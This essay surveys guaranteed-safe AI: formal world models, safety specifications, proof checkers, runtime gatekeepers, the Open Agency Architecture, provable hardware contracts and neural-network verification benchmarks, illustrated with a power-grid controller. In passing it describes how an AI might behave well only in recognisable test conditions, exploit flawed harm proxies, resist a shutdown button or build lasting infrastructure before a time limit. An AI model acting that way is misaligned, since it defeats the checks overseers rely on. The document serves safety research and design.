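# Guaranteed-safe AI and the time needed to build it

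## What guaranteed-safe AI is and why the time available matters

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches in which an AI system goes into use only with a mathematical guarantee, expressed as a number, that its effects on the world stay within agreed limits. The name comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues.

Guaranteed-safe AI is defined as a system with a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components produce together. A safety specification formally states which effects of the system's actions are acceptable. It should express the level of risk that a society has chosen to accept, ideally after public deliberation. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. It has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where it cannot be exact it should err towards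 including too much. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. Its result has to be quantitative: a proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that provably approaches the right value as computation grows.

Dalrymple and colleagues want AI to meet the standard that regulators already apply to aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices. They also report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. AI developers have relied mostly on testing instead. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways around its safety precautions within a day.

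### The three parts on an electricity grid

An electricity grid has to match supply to demand at every moment. If the two drift apart, the frequency of the current leaves its narrow band, equipment disconnects to protect itself, and a region can lose power. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis behind a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), names grid balancing as a candidate for an early demonstration of guaranteed-safe AI. The science is largely settled, the difficulty comes from the number of interacting parts, and operators already have working methods to compare with a new one.

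Suppose an AI system controls such a grid, and once an hour it sets the output of each power station and when the batteries charge.

The world model then consists of equations for the flow of power through the lines, the limits of each station and battery, and the ways demand, wind and sunshine can change. Some of the uncertainty can be given probabilities, because forecasters have long records of the errors in their wind forecasts. But nobody has a sound probability for which line a saboteur would cut, or for how millions of households will react to a new kind of tariff. For these unknowns, a world model can list the possible behaviours without weighting them, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for every one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour in general this way, since a model of people that was both accurate and readable would itself amount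 to a human-level AI.

The safety specification might require that, in any year, the probability of the controller's decisions causing a regional blackout stays below one in a thousand. Checking this takes a world model, because it concerns outcomes. Without one, a verifier can check only the controller's inputs and outputs. It could establish that the controller never orders a station above its rated capacity, which is useful, but a controller can obey every rule of that kind and still black out a city. The work involved depends heavily on how much the specification covers, which could range from a few hand-written limits to nearly everything people care about.

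The verifier's job is to establish the bound for every situation that the world model allows. Written out, if *I* is the set of all starting conditions that the modellers consider plausible, the claim is:

for every condition *C* in *I*, P(blackout | *C*) ≤ *p*

The set *I* can be infinite, but a test covers only a finite number of cases. Suppose the operator runs the controller through 10,000 randomly drawn simulated days and sees no blackout. Ordinary statistics then gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000 days, or one blackout every nine years, which would be a poor record for a national grid. Even that figure holds only if real days resemble the simulated ones, and the controller itself may change that, for example if factories learn its habits and shift their demand in response. Dalrymple and colleagues add a worry specific to capable AI: a system might recognise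 features that occur only in the test environment and behave well only there. A proof covers all modelled conditions, so it leaves no untested cases among them where such behaviour could go unnoticed.

The proof does not cover anything the modellers left out. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to calculate the effect. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers *n* steps, the specification holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. The grid controller makes 8,760 hourly decisions a year. If ε is one in a million, the specification holds for the whole year with probability at least about 99.1%. If ε is one in ten thousand, the same proof guarantees only about 42%.

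For this reason the designs usually include monitoring during operation. A gatekeeper is a system that lets an AI agent act only when its action or policy has been shown to meet the specification. It can also check for measurements that contradict the world model. Switching off the controller would not make the grid safe, so the operator also needs a simpler backup controller, with a guarantee that holds across a wider range of conditions, to bring the grid to a safe state.

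### Finding a proof and checking one

Formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, has a reputation for being slow and expensive, but checking a proof takes far less work than finding one. A proof in a formal language is a string of symbols in which each step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point out that the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length, so finding a valid one means searching an enormous space. Checking a given string takes a single pass. Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, has a checker of about 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof.

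Splitting a problem into parts makes the search much smaller. In a simplified count, finding a proof of length 2*n* requires searching 2^(2*n*) strings, while finding two separate proofs of length *n* requires searching 2^*n* + 2^*n*. For *n* = 20, that is about a trillion strings compared with two million.

A barrier certificate can prove that a controlled system never reaches a dangerous state. For the grid, it is a function that assigns a number to each state. The number must be zero or less in every state from which the controller may start and above zero in every blackout state, and it must never rise while the controller runs, whatever disturbance the world model allows. If such a function exists, no path leads from a permitted start to a blackout, because the number would have to rise along the way. Finding the function may take a long search, but confirming that a proposed function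 has these properties is much less work. The written record of that confirmation is a proof certificate, which a small, simple program can check.

An untrusted AI can therefore do the searching. Nobody needs to know whether it is honest or how it found the function, because a false proof fails the check. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof, but not the proof-checker. Dalrymple also wants black-box AI to do the searching, though he is unsure whether this is feasible. Meanwhile, his programme is exploring a weaker kind of certificate, a checkable record of a randomised calculation that approaches the correct answer.

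Tegmark and Omohundro go further and argue, from a theorem of Kurt Gödel's, that if a safety property of a finite machine has no proof, some sequence of events can violate it. The logic is right, but it gives little assurance that a proof can be found in time. A proof may exist but be far too long for anyone to find, so after a year of failed searching, the grid operator can't tell whether the claim is false or just hard to prove.

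### The trusted base

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be correct for the proof to mean what it seems to mean. It includes the checker, which is small enough for people to read line by line, and the machine that runs the checker and the controller. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend proof to the hardware, with chips that run only programs with valid proofs, and with sensors and tamper detection built to the same standard. The verified mathematical function must also be translated into software that runs on the machine, and Dalrymple lists a high-assurance tool for that translation only as a stretch goal.

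Most of the difficulty is in the world model and the specification, because no 300-line program can confirm that a set of equations describes the British grid or that a formula captures what people mean by harm. Dalrymple calls the world models the root of trust for the whole certification and says that teams of humans must audit them. He expects near-human-level AI assistants to help draft them under the supervision of experts in the field.

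Mistakes in the model matter more when a strong AI is doing the search. Suppose the modellers forgot that transformers overheat after several hours near their limit. A mediocre controller might never run them that way, but a very good one will, because the model includes no penalty for using the extra capacity. The proof is valid, but the transformers still burn out. Dalrymple and colleagues make the general point that a proxy for harm in a specification can work in normal conditions but stop tracking actual harm once a strong optimiser targets it.

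### Takeoff, the window and the puzzle

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. Writers on AI define fast and slow takeoff differently, but a workable division is weeks or months for fast and years or more for slow.

The development window is the time available to build and deploy safety guarantees before AI without them could cause a catastrophe. The window has already opened, and when it closes depends only partly on takeoff. It could close early if a system well short of human level in most respects could bring down critical infrastructure. A slow takeoff tends to keep the window open longer, and it prolongs the period in which AI can do much of the verification work but is not yet beyond control. Developers or governments could also lengthen the window by agreeing to wait.

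The main programmes all count on AI for part of the work:

- The Open Agency Architecture, which GreaterWrong's *Open Agency Architecture* credits to Dalrymple and Eric Drexler among others, would use AI close to human level to build a detailed simulation of the world, in the summary that the essay *Gaia Network* quotes, and would verify a powerful AI inside it.
- ARIA's Safeguarded AI, its successor, adapts leading AI models to help experts write world models and to search for proofs, and aims at a working gatekeeper in at least one narrow domain.
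- Tegmark and Omohundro's provably safe systems would have AI write software that carries its own proof, for hardware that runs nothing else.
- Scientist AI, the proposal of Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, is an AI without goals of its own that estimates the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, so that a guardrail can block it.

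Without strong AI help, the guarantees need years of work by scarce specialists, but strong help arrives when little time remains to use it. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge this problem for one of their routes, in which an AI turns its black-box knowledge into code that people can verify. They write that this may take human-level general intelligence, and some researchers think it would be too late by then. In Tegmark and Omohundro's alternative, a second AI produces the code by inspecting the first one's trained network from outside.

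Dalrymple and colleagues are more hopeful about proofs. They think AI short of human-level general ability could automate much of the work of proving at close to expert standard. They also think it could do so fairly safely, because an agent that deals only with a theorem-prover learns little about the outside world. If they are right, AI will be able to help with proofs earlier than with everything else.

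An example with invented figures shows why the timing of that help matters. Suppose the guarantees for some class of systems need fifteen years of work without AI help, and only five years are available. If strong AI help arrives after four years, eleven years of work must be done in one, so the work has to go eleven times faster. If help arrives after two years, thirteen years of work must be done in three, which requires a little over a fourfold speed-up. This assumes that AI speeds up every part of the work equally. Suppose instead that two of the remaining years are audits of the world model that only people can do. In the first case, no speed-up of the proofs is then enough, because the audits alone take longer than the one year left. In the second, the audits leave one year for the other eleven years of work, so that work has to go eleven times faster.

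## Deciding what the guarantee has to cover

The time needed to build a guarantee depends first on what it has to cover. Proving that an electronic lock opens only for the right code requires a description of the lock. Proving that a controller will not black out a region requires a model of the grid, the weather and the customers. A guarantee for a powerful AI that acts across the whole world requires a model of nearly everything the AI could affect. An estimate of the time needed therefore means little unless it specifies what the guarantee covers.

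### How strict each part can be

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models, safety specifications and verifiers on separate scales. A higher level means an approach would give more safety if it succeeded, though it would not always take more work.

The scale for world models runs from 0 to 5. At Level 0 there is no model, and the assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. At Level 1 a trained black box simulates the world. For the grid, this could be a neural network trained on years of records to predict the next hour, with no equations to inspect. At Level 2 machine learning produces models with explicit causes and probabilities, and people test whether the machine-learning system gives enough weight to models that scientists already use. At Level 3 experts fully audit such models, so power engineers would check every equation for the lines, stations and batteries.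 A Level 4 model comes with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics, so it covers everything those laws allow. Every current and voltage that could occur in a real line would have to fall within the model's ranges.

Level 5 has no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. An example is a program that never orders a power station to run above its rated capacity, whatever data it receives. Few useful claims are true in every world, but those few can be among the easier ones to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow one system to mix levels, for instance with sensors at Level 5 and a much weaker model of how people behave.

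Specifications range from Level 0, which means no specification, to Level 7. At Level 1, human judges rely on their intuitions, as when a panel of engineers reviews a controller's decisions. At Level 2, a black-box AI interprets a rule written in ordinary language. Level 3 uses hand-written formal rules for limited properties, such as a maximum current for each line. At Level 4, the rules are in formal logic, but a neural network decides which physical states count as, say, an injury. At Level 5, AI writes the specification in parts, and people audit every part. Level 6 is a comprehensive specification written by hand. For the grid, it would have to cover the hospital whose backup generator fails and the household that can't heat its home. Level 7 would encode everything people might want in any context.

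Defining "harm" shows how much work separates Level 3 from Level 6. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition in which an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than some default and an alternative event would have led to a better one. Suppose a household loses power for a day because the controller left a reserve station idle. Normal supply is the default, and starting the station would have prevented the outage, so the decision harmed the household. But where outages happen every week, the modellers would first have to decide what the default is. They would also have to decide whether to count a fire started by candles lit during the outage.

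A specification at any level needs a limit that a system can fully reach. An instruction to make the grid as reliable as possible has none, so a strong optimiser would always have a reason to push further.

Verifiers run from 0 to 10:

- Levels 1 to 3 are tests, which may be improvised, standardised or partly randomised. Running every candidate controller through the same 500 recorded days would be Level 2.
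- Levels 4 and 5 use fuzzing, in which a tool keeps changing the inputs in search of a failure. At Level 5 the tool also watches the system's internal states, so it could look for combinations of weather and broken lines that push the grid controller into unusual behaviour.
- Levels 6 and 7 sample in a way that would cover every case if it ran forever. Level 7 searches the most suspicious cases first.
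- Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered when the sampling stops.
- Level 9 gives a proven upper limit on the probability of failure, such as one blackout in a thousand years under the world model.
- Level 10 requires, in addition, a proof short enough for people to read and check.

Dalrymple and colleagues require Level 8 or above for a strong guarantee. They consider Level 9 enough for formal proofs, since people need to understand only the checker. ARIA's programme accepts a little less, as Dalrymple widened the range to Levels 7 to 9 in the revised version of his thesis. This makes the work easier, but at Level 7 nobody can calculate how far the estimate is from the truth when the system goes into use.

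The formal definition shows why a broader target takes more work in all three parts. A policy π chooses actions from past observations and actions. A world model *m* takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what could happen next. The specification ψ gives each pair (π, *m*) a number between 0 and 1, the verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. Adding states to *m* therefore means that the specification and the verifier have more to cover. Ten power lines that may each be working or broken have 1,024 combinations, and thirty lines have more than a billion. A good certificate covers them all without checking each one, but it usually becomes harder to find as the number of combinations grows.

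### A verified component

The least ambitious target is a single piece of software or hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a computer that nobody can log in to without the correct credentials, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place, stop after a set time or can be shut off remotely. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) describes a project to verify the messaging app Signal.

Such components need only a small world model. When a program is translated from C into the safer language Rust, for example, the model has to cover the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. The specification requires the two programs to behave identically and rules out certain classes of security flaw. By 2024 researchers had solved simple cases, such as functions that compute a result and change nothing else. General translation was harder, partly because the two versions of a program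 can have very different structures.

To write the specification for a verified replacement of an old program, engineers have to work out what the old program was supposed to do, and its code may be the only record. If they copy the code's behaviour exactly, they may copy its mistakes as well.

A narrow guarantee can also miss the danger that prompted it. Tegmark and Omohundro think it is quite easy to specify that nobody gains access to a computer without valid credentials. But for 15 years, they report, the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was eight zeros, so even a perfectly verified lock would have opened for anyone who typed them.

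A guarantee for a DNA synthesiser, which builds strands of DNA to order, can become much harder to prove as it covers more. Dalrymple and colleagues list a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easy early tasks. If those pathogens are a fixed list of sequences, the proof only has to cover a comparison with the list, and an attacker might get around it with an altered sequence. In their harder version, an AI rejects any sequence that could help to produce a pathogen or a toxic chemical. The world model must then relate molecular structure to disease, and biologists don't know enough to describe that relationship completely.

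### A gatekeeper for one domain

In ARIA's first thesis, Dalrymple describes a workflow for building a gatekeeper with three AI components, each adapted from a leading general-purpose model.

One component helps people write the model. It extracts figures from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and sensor records, proposes equations and discusses changes with the experts, much as programmers review each other's code. The same team then writes down what counts as safe and what counts as doing the job well.

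Another component turns a powerful AI model into a controller that is easier to verify, for example by removing parts of the network or training a smaller one to imitate it. How much proof the gatekeeper needs depends on whether the network itself is verified or its actions are checked during operation. If the verifier finds a situation where the controller breaks the specification, that situation can be added to the training data.

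The remaining component searches for proofs and produces certificates, which a formally verified checker accepts or rejects. A typical claim is that if condition *A* holds at time *t*₀, the probability of condition *B* at time *t*₁ lies within a given range. For the grid, *A* might be a steady frequency and sufficient reserves at noon, and *B* a blackout by one o'clock. If the proof shows that the probability of a blackout is at most one in ten million for each hour, the probability over the 8,760 hours of a year is at most about 0.09%, just within a limit of one in a thousand. This sum is valid only if every hour also ends in a state that meets condition *A* for the next.

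The length of time a guarantee covers is also a choice. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. Shorter periods make the proofs easier. They also help with errors in the world model, provided that the operator finds and corrects those errors between approvals. At the hourly error rate that cut the grid's yearly guarantee to 42%, a one-day guarantee still holds with probability at least 99.8%, but without such corrections, 365 daily guarantees in a row bring the figure back to 42%.

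Dalrymple chose his criteria for early domains to keep the modelling manageable. The problem should come in many sizes, so that a team can begin with a few power stations and work up to sizes that current methods can't handle. Its behaviour should not depend too sensitively on small differences in its starting conditions, and better control should be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. A chatbot that gives personal advice would be a bad choice because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, a robust rule against harmful advice needs a very detailed world model, since the harm depends on many facts about the person's life.

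Even so, ARIA's plan includes more work than a single domain requires. Dalrymple wants one modelling language that covers differential equations, random processes and probabilistic programs, so that models from different fields can be joined. For instance, an epidemic model and a grid model in the same language could represent how a lockdown changes the demand for electricity. Building the first gatekeeper therefore includes much of the work on tools that later ones could reuse, and a team that wanted only a grid controller could do without some of those tools.

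Adoption is part of this target. Dalrymple wants to demonstrate a controller that beats uncertified ones on performance and resilience, and then have an organisation keep such a system in everyday use. After criticism of a previous version, he scheduled the first funding for applications earlier so that users' needs could shape the tools. The plan also includes procedures for the people affected to agree on acceptable risks and decide whether a system goes into use.

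### A world model broad enough to end the period of acute danger

Before the ARIA programme, Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, had a much larger target. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022), Dalrymple looked for an AI system that could help end the "acute risk period" by ethical means and without creating worse risks of its own. The acute risk period is the time in which one reckless or hostile group with powerful AI could cause a catastrophe.

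The Open Agency Architecture takes its name from Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*, which proposes dividing large tasks among AI systems as an organisation divides them among departments. Some systems propose plans, others criticise them, others carry out limited steps, and independent monitors follow the results. Any of these systems may be highly capable, but none both makes a secret plan and carries it out. Drexler relies on this separation to limit the damage when an AI does not do quite what people intended. The Open Agency Architecture adds a formal world model and proof.

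AI services called modellers first turn scientific data and human ideas into one formal model of the world at many scales. davidad wants to reduce the human share of this work to something like code review. Some modellers look for sequences of events that the model permits but that would astonish an expert, since these may reveal mistakes. The model is infra-Bayesian, which here means that it contains sets of probability distributions and a policy has to do well under the least favourable distribution.

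Elicitors then help people express their wishes in the language of the world model. Some search for futures that satisfy every stated wish but that people would still hate. If they find one, something is missing from the specification.

The search for a policy uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) inside the world model. Different weightings of people's wishes produce different policies.

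Model checking examines how each policy could go wrong. The algorithm divides the possible situations into groups, calculates a limit on the worst outcome in each group, sets aside the groups that are provably safe, and divides the others again. AI suggests where to divide, and a bad suggestion wastes computing time but cannot make an unsafe policy pass. The policy search also uses the worst cases as training material.

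A bargaining program next chooses a policy that nobody could improve for one party without making it worse for another. Representatives of the parties receive reports on this policy and on where the world is heading without it, then vote on whether to go ahead. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which Davidad proofread, Kolly and Segerie ask who these parties would be. The candidates include countries, religions, companies and future generations, and somebody would have to decide how much weight each one gets.

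The approved high-level policy gives small tasks to narrow agents, and both the policy and the agents have time limits. Kolly and Segerie suggest, for example, a week for the policy and a minute for a narrow agent. An agent's reward turns negative if it has not shut down in an orderly way by its deadline. They call this a shutdown timer, which is easier to define than a shutdown button that an AI would have no reason to resist.

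The plan depends on four hypotheses:

- Scientific sufficiency: people can build a world model that is accurate enough to end the period of acute danger and that a group of humans fully understands. Kolly and Segerie think it could start at quantum chemistry and leave out more fundamental physics, because a policy that passed the checks would avoid risky physics experiments. The main objections concern the model's size and completeness.
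- Deontic sufficiency: there are understandable features of possible futures that, if all of them stay near zero, make human survival very likely.
- Model-checking feasibility: a verified algorithm can put reliable limits on a policy's behaviour, and this becomes possible soon enough for a sufficiently strong coalition to gain by switching to the plan.
- Time-bounded optimisation: developers can train capable agents to work within a time limit and avoid fixing the world's future permanently.

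Deontic sufficiency requires much less than a complete theory of human values. Kolly and Segerie report the example of a person who knows nothing about music but can still protect your hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. Many of the guaranteed features would describe boundaries that the AI must not cross, such as the one between a person's body and its surroundings. Such rules could cover violence and pandemics but not cancer, which develops inside the body's boundary.

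It is less clear how long such rules have to last. Kolly and Segerie describe him as optimistic about rules that keep people safe for a few weeks, until somebody finds a better solution. In his own post, he suggests a time limit of some decades for the top-level policy. Rules that are good enough for a few weeks may leave out slow harms, such as the gradual loss of people's ability to run their own institutions. A specification meant to last decades would have to include them and would take longer to write.

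A time limit can remove an agent's reward for acting after the deadline, but anything the agent has built by then remains. The agent may spend its first years building infrastructure on a planetary scale.

davidad considers all four hypotheses plausible and is most confident about time limits. He also expects any failure to show before deployment, so that the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". For model checking this is convincing, because without a proof the policy does not go into use. It is less convincing for the specification. If everyone forgot a kind of harm, the proof would still succeed, and the only warning would come from the elicitors' search or from a human reviewer. A harmless failure would also use up years.

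In March 2024 he marked the post as largely superseded by his ARIA thesis, although he still regards Safeguarded AI as an open agency architecture. The thesis keeps defence against rogue AI as an eventual application but starts with separate, useful systems that make society more resilient, so the world model can grow one field at a time.

### Proof requirements in code and machines

Tegmark and Omohundro have the same worldwide ambition, but they want dangerous machines everywhere to carry out only actions that come with a proof. They do not plan to verify one powerful policy against a model of the world.

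Tegmark and Omohundro's smallest unit is proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof that it will meet a given specification when run. George Necula introduced the idea in the 1990s for modest properties, such as a program never confusing one type of data with another. They would extend it to the behaviour of advanced AI. They divide the work into discovering an algorithm, specifying what the code must do, writing the code and proving that it complies. AI would do most of this, while people would keep control of the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the finished code will generally not be a neural network, because the inner workings of neural networks look too messy to verify. Tegmark still held this view in his 2025 talk, where he argued that when a scientist invents a new way to fly a rocket, engineers write the method down as a program and verify it rather than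 putting the scientist on board to steer.

Provably compliant hardware would run only code of this kind. Provable contracts would extend the check to physical actions. Each contract is a set of formal conditions that secure hardware checks before, for example, a drone takes off or a laboratory machine starts. These contracts generalise blockchain "smart contracts", which are programs that carry out a transaction automatically once its conditions hold. Meta-contracts would govern changes to contracts, for instance through a voting procedure. In *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2023), "provable" means that the harm must be impossible under the laws of physics.

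Tegmark and Omohundro apply this to a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make it and spreads it with drones. The design software would not produce a virus without a proof that it was safe for humans. The chips would not run an uncertified AI, the DNA synthesiser would reject the order, and the drones would not fly. The group would have to defeat all of these checks.

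They would first protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then the chips that run advanced AI, along with the factories and supply chains behind those chips. Controlling chips could also limit how fast AI advances, which might create more time for the rest of the plan.

Each component of the proposal can be useful before the others exist, but the proposal still needs a good deal of knowledge about the world. A DNA synthesiser can require a proof that a sequence is safe for humans only if someone has defined "safe for humans" in terms of a sequence. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells. The conditions of the contracts would therefore contain parts of the Open Agency Architecture's world model.

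Hardware is also hard to prove things about. Tegmark and Omohundro list a formal framework for compliant hardware as an unsolved problem. The framework would have to treat a lock or a motor as an approximate computation and limit the error. They also want proof that a device would detect every physically possible form of tampering, so that it could then erase its secret keys. An attacker could disable such devices by setting off the detectors.

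Finally, the scheme has to be nearly universal. Tegmark and Omohundro compare it with drug regulation, under which a company must show that a product is safe before selling it, except that the hardware would enforce the rule. Regulators could require every maker of powerful chips to build in the check. But chips already in use would lack it, and a single country that went on making chips without it could supply everyone else.

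The table sets out what each target requires, with separate rows for the two worldwide plans.

| Target | What people must model | What they must specify | What they must prove | Who must adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verified component, such as a login system | Its inputs, its hardware and the attacker's abilities | The exact behaviour of the component | That the code or circuit complies for every permitted input | The component's makers and users |
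| A gatekeeper for one domain, such as a power grid | The equipment, the weather and the range of customer behaviour | An agreed limit on the probability of harm, and what counts as good performance | That the controller stays within the limit for a set period, and that a simpler backup is safe in a wider range of conditions | The operator, its regulator and the people who bear the risk |
| The Open Agency Architecture | Nearly everything a powerful AI could affect, from chemistry to society | Features that together make human survival very likely, and what the AI should achieve | Limits on a worldwide policy's behaviour under every model in the set, until its time limit | A coalition strong enough to carry out the plan, which also agrees on the goals |
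| Tegmark and Omohundro's provable contracts | Each dangerous device, the physical attacks on it and the effects of what it makes | The conditions for each dangerous action, and the rules for changing them | That all code complies, and that the hardware enforces the conditions and detects tampering | Makers and owners of powerful chips and dangerous equipment throughout the world |

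## Deciding whether to verify the network or each action

Most of these targets rely on a neural network to make decisions. To establish safety, its builders can either prove a property of the whole network before anyone uses it, so that the proof covers everything the network might do, or check each action or plan the network proposes before it is carried out. This choice affects feasibility more than any other, because existing tools can't verify anything close to a frontier AI model, but a checker can judge an action without looking inside the network that proposed it.

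### Proving a property of the whole network

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units called neurons. A common kind of neuron computes a sum of its inputs using fixed weights, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. To verify a network, a tool has to show that a property of the output holds for every input in a given range.

Take a tiny network that decides how hard a battery should discharge. Its input *x* is the shortfall in grid frequency, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and its output *y* is a share of the battery's full power. It has two neurons, *a* and *b*:

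- *a* = max(0, *x*)
- *b* = max(0, *x* − 0.5)
- *y* = *a* − 2*b*

The operator wants a proof that *y* never exceeds 0.6.

Bound propagation calculates the range of values each part of the network can take, layer by layer. If *x* lies between −1 and 1, then *a* lies between 0 and 1 and *b* between 0 and 0.5, so *y* is at most 1. This limit is correct but too loose, because it combines the largest *a* with the smallest *b*, and no single input produces both.

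Better tools track how each neuron depends on the input by enclosing its value between straight lines. For every *x* in the range, *a* is at most (*x* + 1)/2 and *b* is at least (*x* − 0.5)/4. Therefore *y* is at most (*x* + 1)/2 − (*x* − 0.5)/2 = 0.75, which is a closer bound but still above 0.6.

Branch-and-bound then splits the problem into cases. If *x* is zero or less, both neurons output zero, and so does the network. If *x* is zero or more, *a* equals *x* exactly and *b* is at least (*x* − 0.5)/2, so *y* is at most *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5. The output stays below 0.6 in both cases, which completes the proof.

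Splitting doubles the number of cases for each neuron that might be on or off, so a network with 300 such neurons has up to about 10^90 cases. The method works only when good bounds settle large groups of cases at once, as they did here for every *x* below zero.

### What the verification competitions show

Researchers compare such tools every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which aims to compare their scalability and speed objectively (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Each problem consists of a network, a range of inputs, a property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by proving the property or finding an input that violates it. The results below are for α,β-CROWN, the overall winner in 2025, which combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor.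 They come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

| Network | Parameters | Property | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for sentences put to chatbots | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's variants gets the same label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | Ten rules for the advice over ranges of five inputs | 186 of 186 |
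| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 | 125 of 200 |
| Predictors of power flow in a grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | Grid limits hold within a tolerance near a known pattern of demand | 63 of 69 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when between one and all of the pixel values change slightly | 18 of 18 |

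Verification tools have become much faster. Proofs for the aircraft networks originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

Parameter count alone predicts difficulty poorly. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times larger than the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved every VGG-16 problem and left more than a third of the transformer problems open. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, multiply quantities that depend on the input, and straight-line bounds on such products are loose. The benchmark also excluded images that a simpler method could already verify, so the 62.5% success rate on the transformer problems understates the rate on ordinary images. But its networks had also been made easier to verify. Each had only two or three layers, with a standard component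 replaced, and classified about 60% of the images correctly.

Frontier language models are much larger than VGG-16. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, more than a thousand times as many, and developers now rarely publish the number. Even a tool that could handle that size would need a property to prove. A proof for VGG-16 covers small changes to one picture, but a language model accepts any text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 fragments. Proving a property such as "the answer does no harm" would also require a world model.

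For the sentence classifiers, such a proof leaves out the separate, larger language model that first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The tools verify only the small classifier that reads those numbers. Even so, α,β-CROWN found violations in 647 of the 1,080 cases.

The competition includes networks that predict how much each power station on a grid should generate. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 58 properties, such as a limit on overloading the lines, disproved five and left six open. Each proof covers small changes to one pattern of demand, and Kaulen and colleagues note that these changes do not exactly match physical laws.

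Nearly all of these properties are open-loop, meaning they concern a single output. But a controller's output changes the grid, which changes the controller's next input, so a safe operator needs guarantees about the whole loop. Sasaki et al. (2026) report on a separate competition for these closed-loop problems, where errors in the bounds can accumulate from step to step.

Verification tools also make mistakes. In one benchmark, all 50 properties were false, but the violations were hard to find. NeuralSAT, the runner-up overall, reported proofs for 12 of these properties, and another tool reported proofs for 18. Rounding can also cause errors, since some violations appeared on one machine and not on another. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, the verification tool is part of the trusted base.

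### Checking each action, with a backup ready

The alternative, runtime verification, checks each action the network proposes before it is carried out. The checker must establish that the action is safe and that the system can still be brought to safety if the checker rejects the next one.

Suppose a grid battery must always hold at least 20 megawatt-hours for an emergency restart, and the AI controller can discharge at most 15 in an hour. The backup controller starts a gas-fired station and then recharges the battery, but the station takes up to an hour to start, and the battery can lose another 15 in that time. The checker therefore allows an hour of full discharge only if the battery holds at least 50. That hour can reduce the charge from 50 to 35. The checker then rejects any further discharge by the AI controller, the backup takes over, and the charge falls to 20 at worst before it rises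 again.

The proof must show that the backup is safe from every state with a charge of 35 or more, and that no permitted action takes the charge below 35. Neither part involves the AI controller, so it can have a trillion parameters, and its developers can retrain it every week without a new proof. If the checker runs out of time before finishing a proof, it rejects the action and the backup takes over, which reduces performance somewhat but does not make the system unsafe.

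Shielding does much of this work in advance. In the probabilistic version, modellers describe the system as a set of states, with the probability that each action leads from one state to another. For every action in every state, a program calculates the probability of an accident, assuming the controller acts as safely as possible afterwards. During operation, the shield removes any action whose risk is above a threshold, and the AI chooses among the rest. Looking up the risks is fast, but the program has to calculate them for every state. A model with ten levels of battery charge, twenty levels of demand and ten lines that can each be working or broken (1,024 combinations) already has about 205,000 states.

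A backup controller needs its own proof, which a barrier certificate can provide. A related tool, the Lyapunov function, shows that the system returns to a desired state. It assigns zero to that state and a positive number to every other state, and the number must fall at every step. If *d* is the deviation of the grid's frequency and the controller halves it every second, then *d*² works as a Lyapunov function, because it falls to a quarter of its value each second. If the controller overcorrected and turned *d* into −1.2*d*, *d*² would rise by 44%.

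For complicated systems, people rarely guess the right function. Researchers can train a neural network to represent it, then use bound propagation and branch-and-bound to check the conditions in every state. The result is a neural certificate. The network is small because it only describes the danger, and the verification covers both the controller and the model of its surroundings together.

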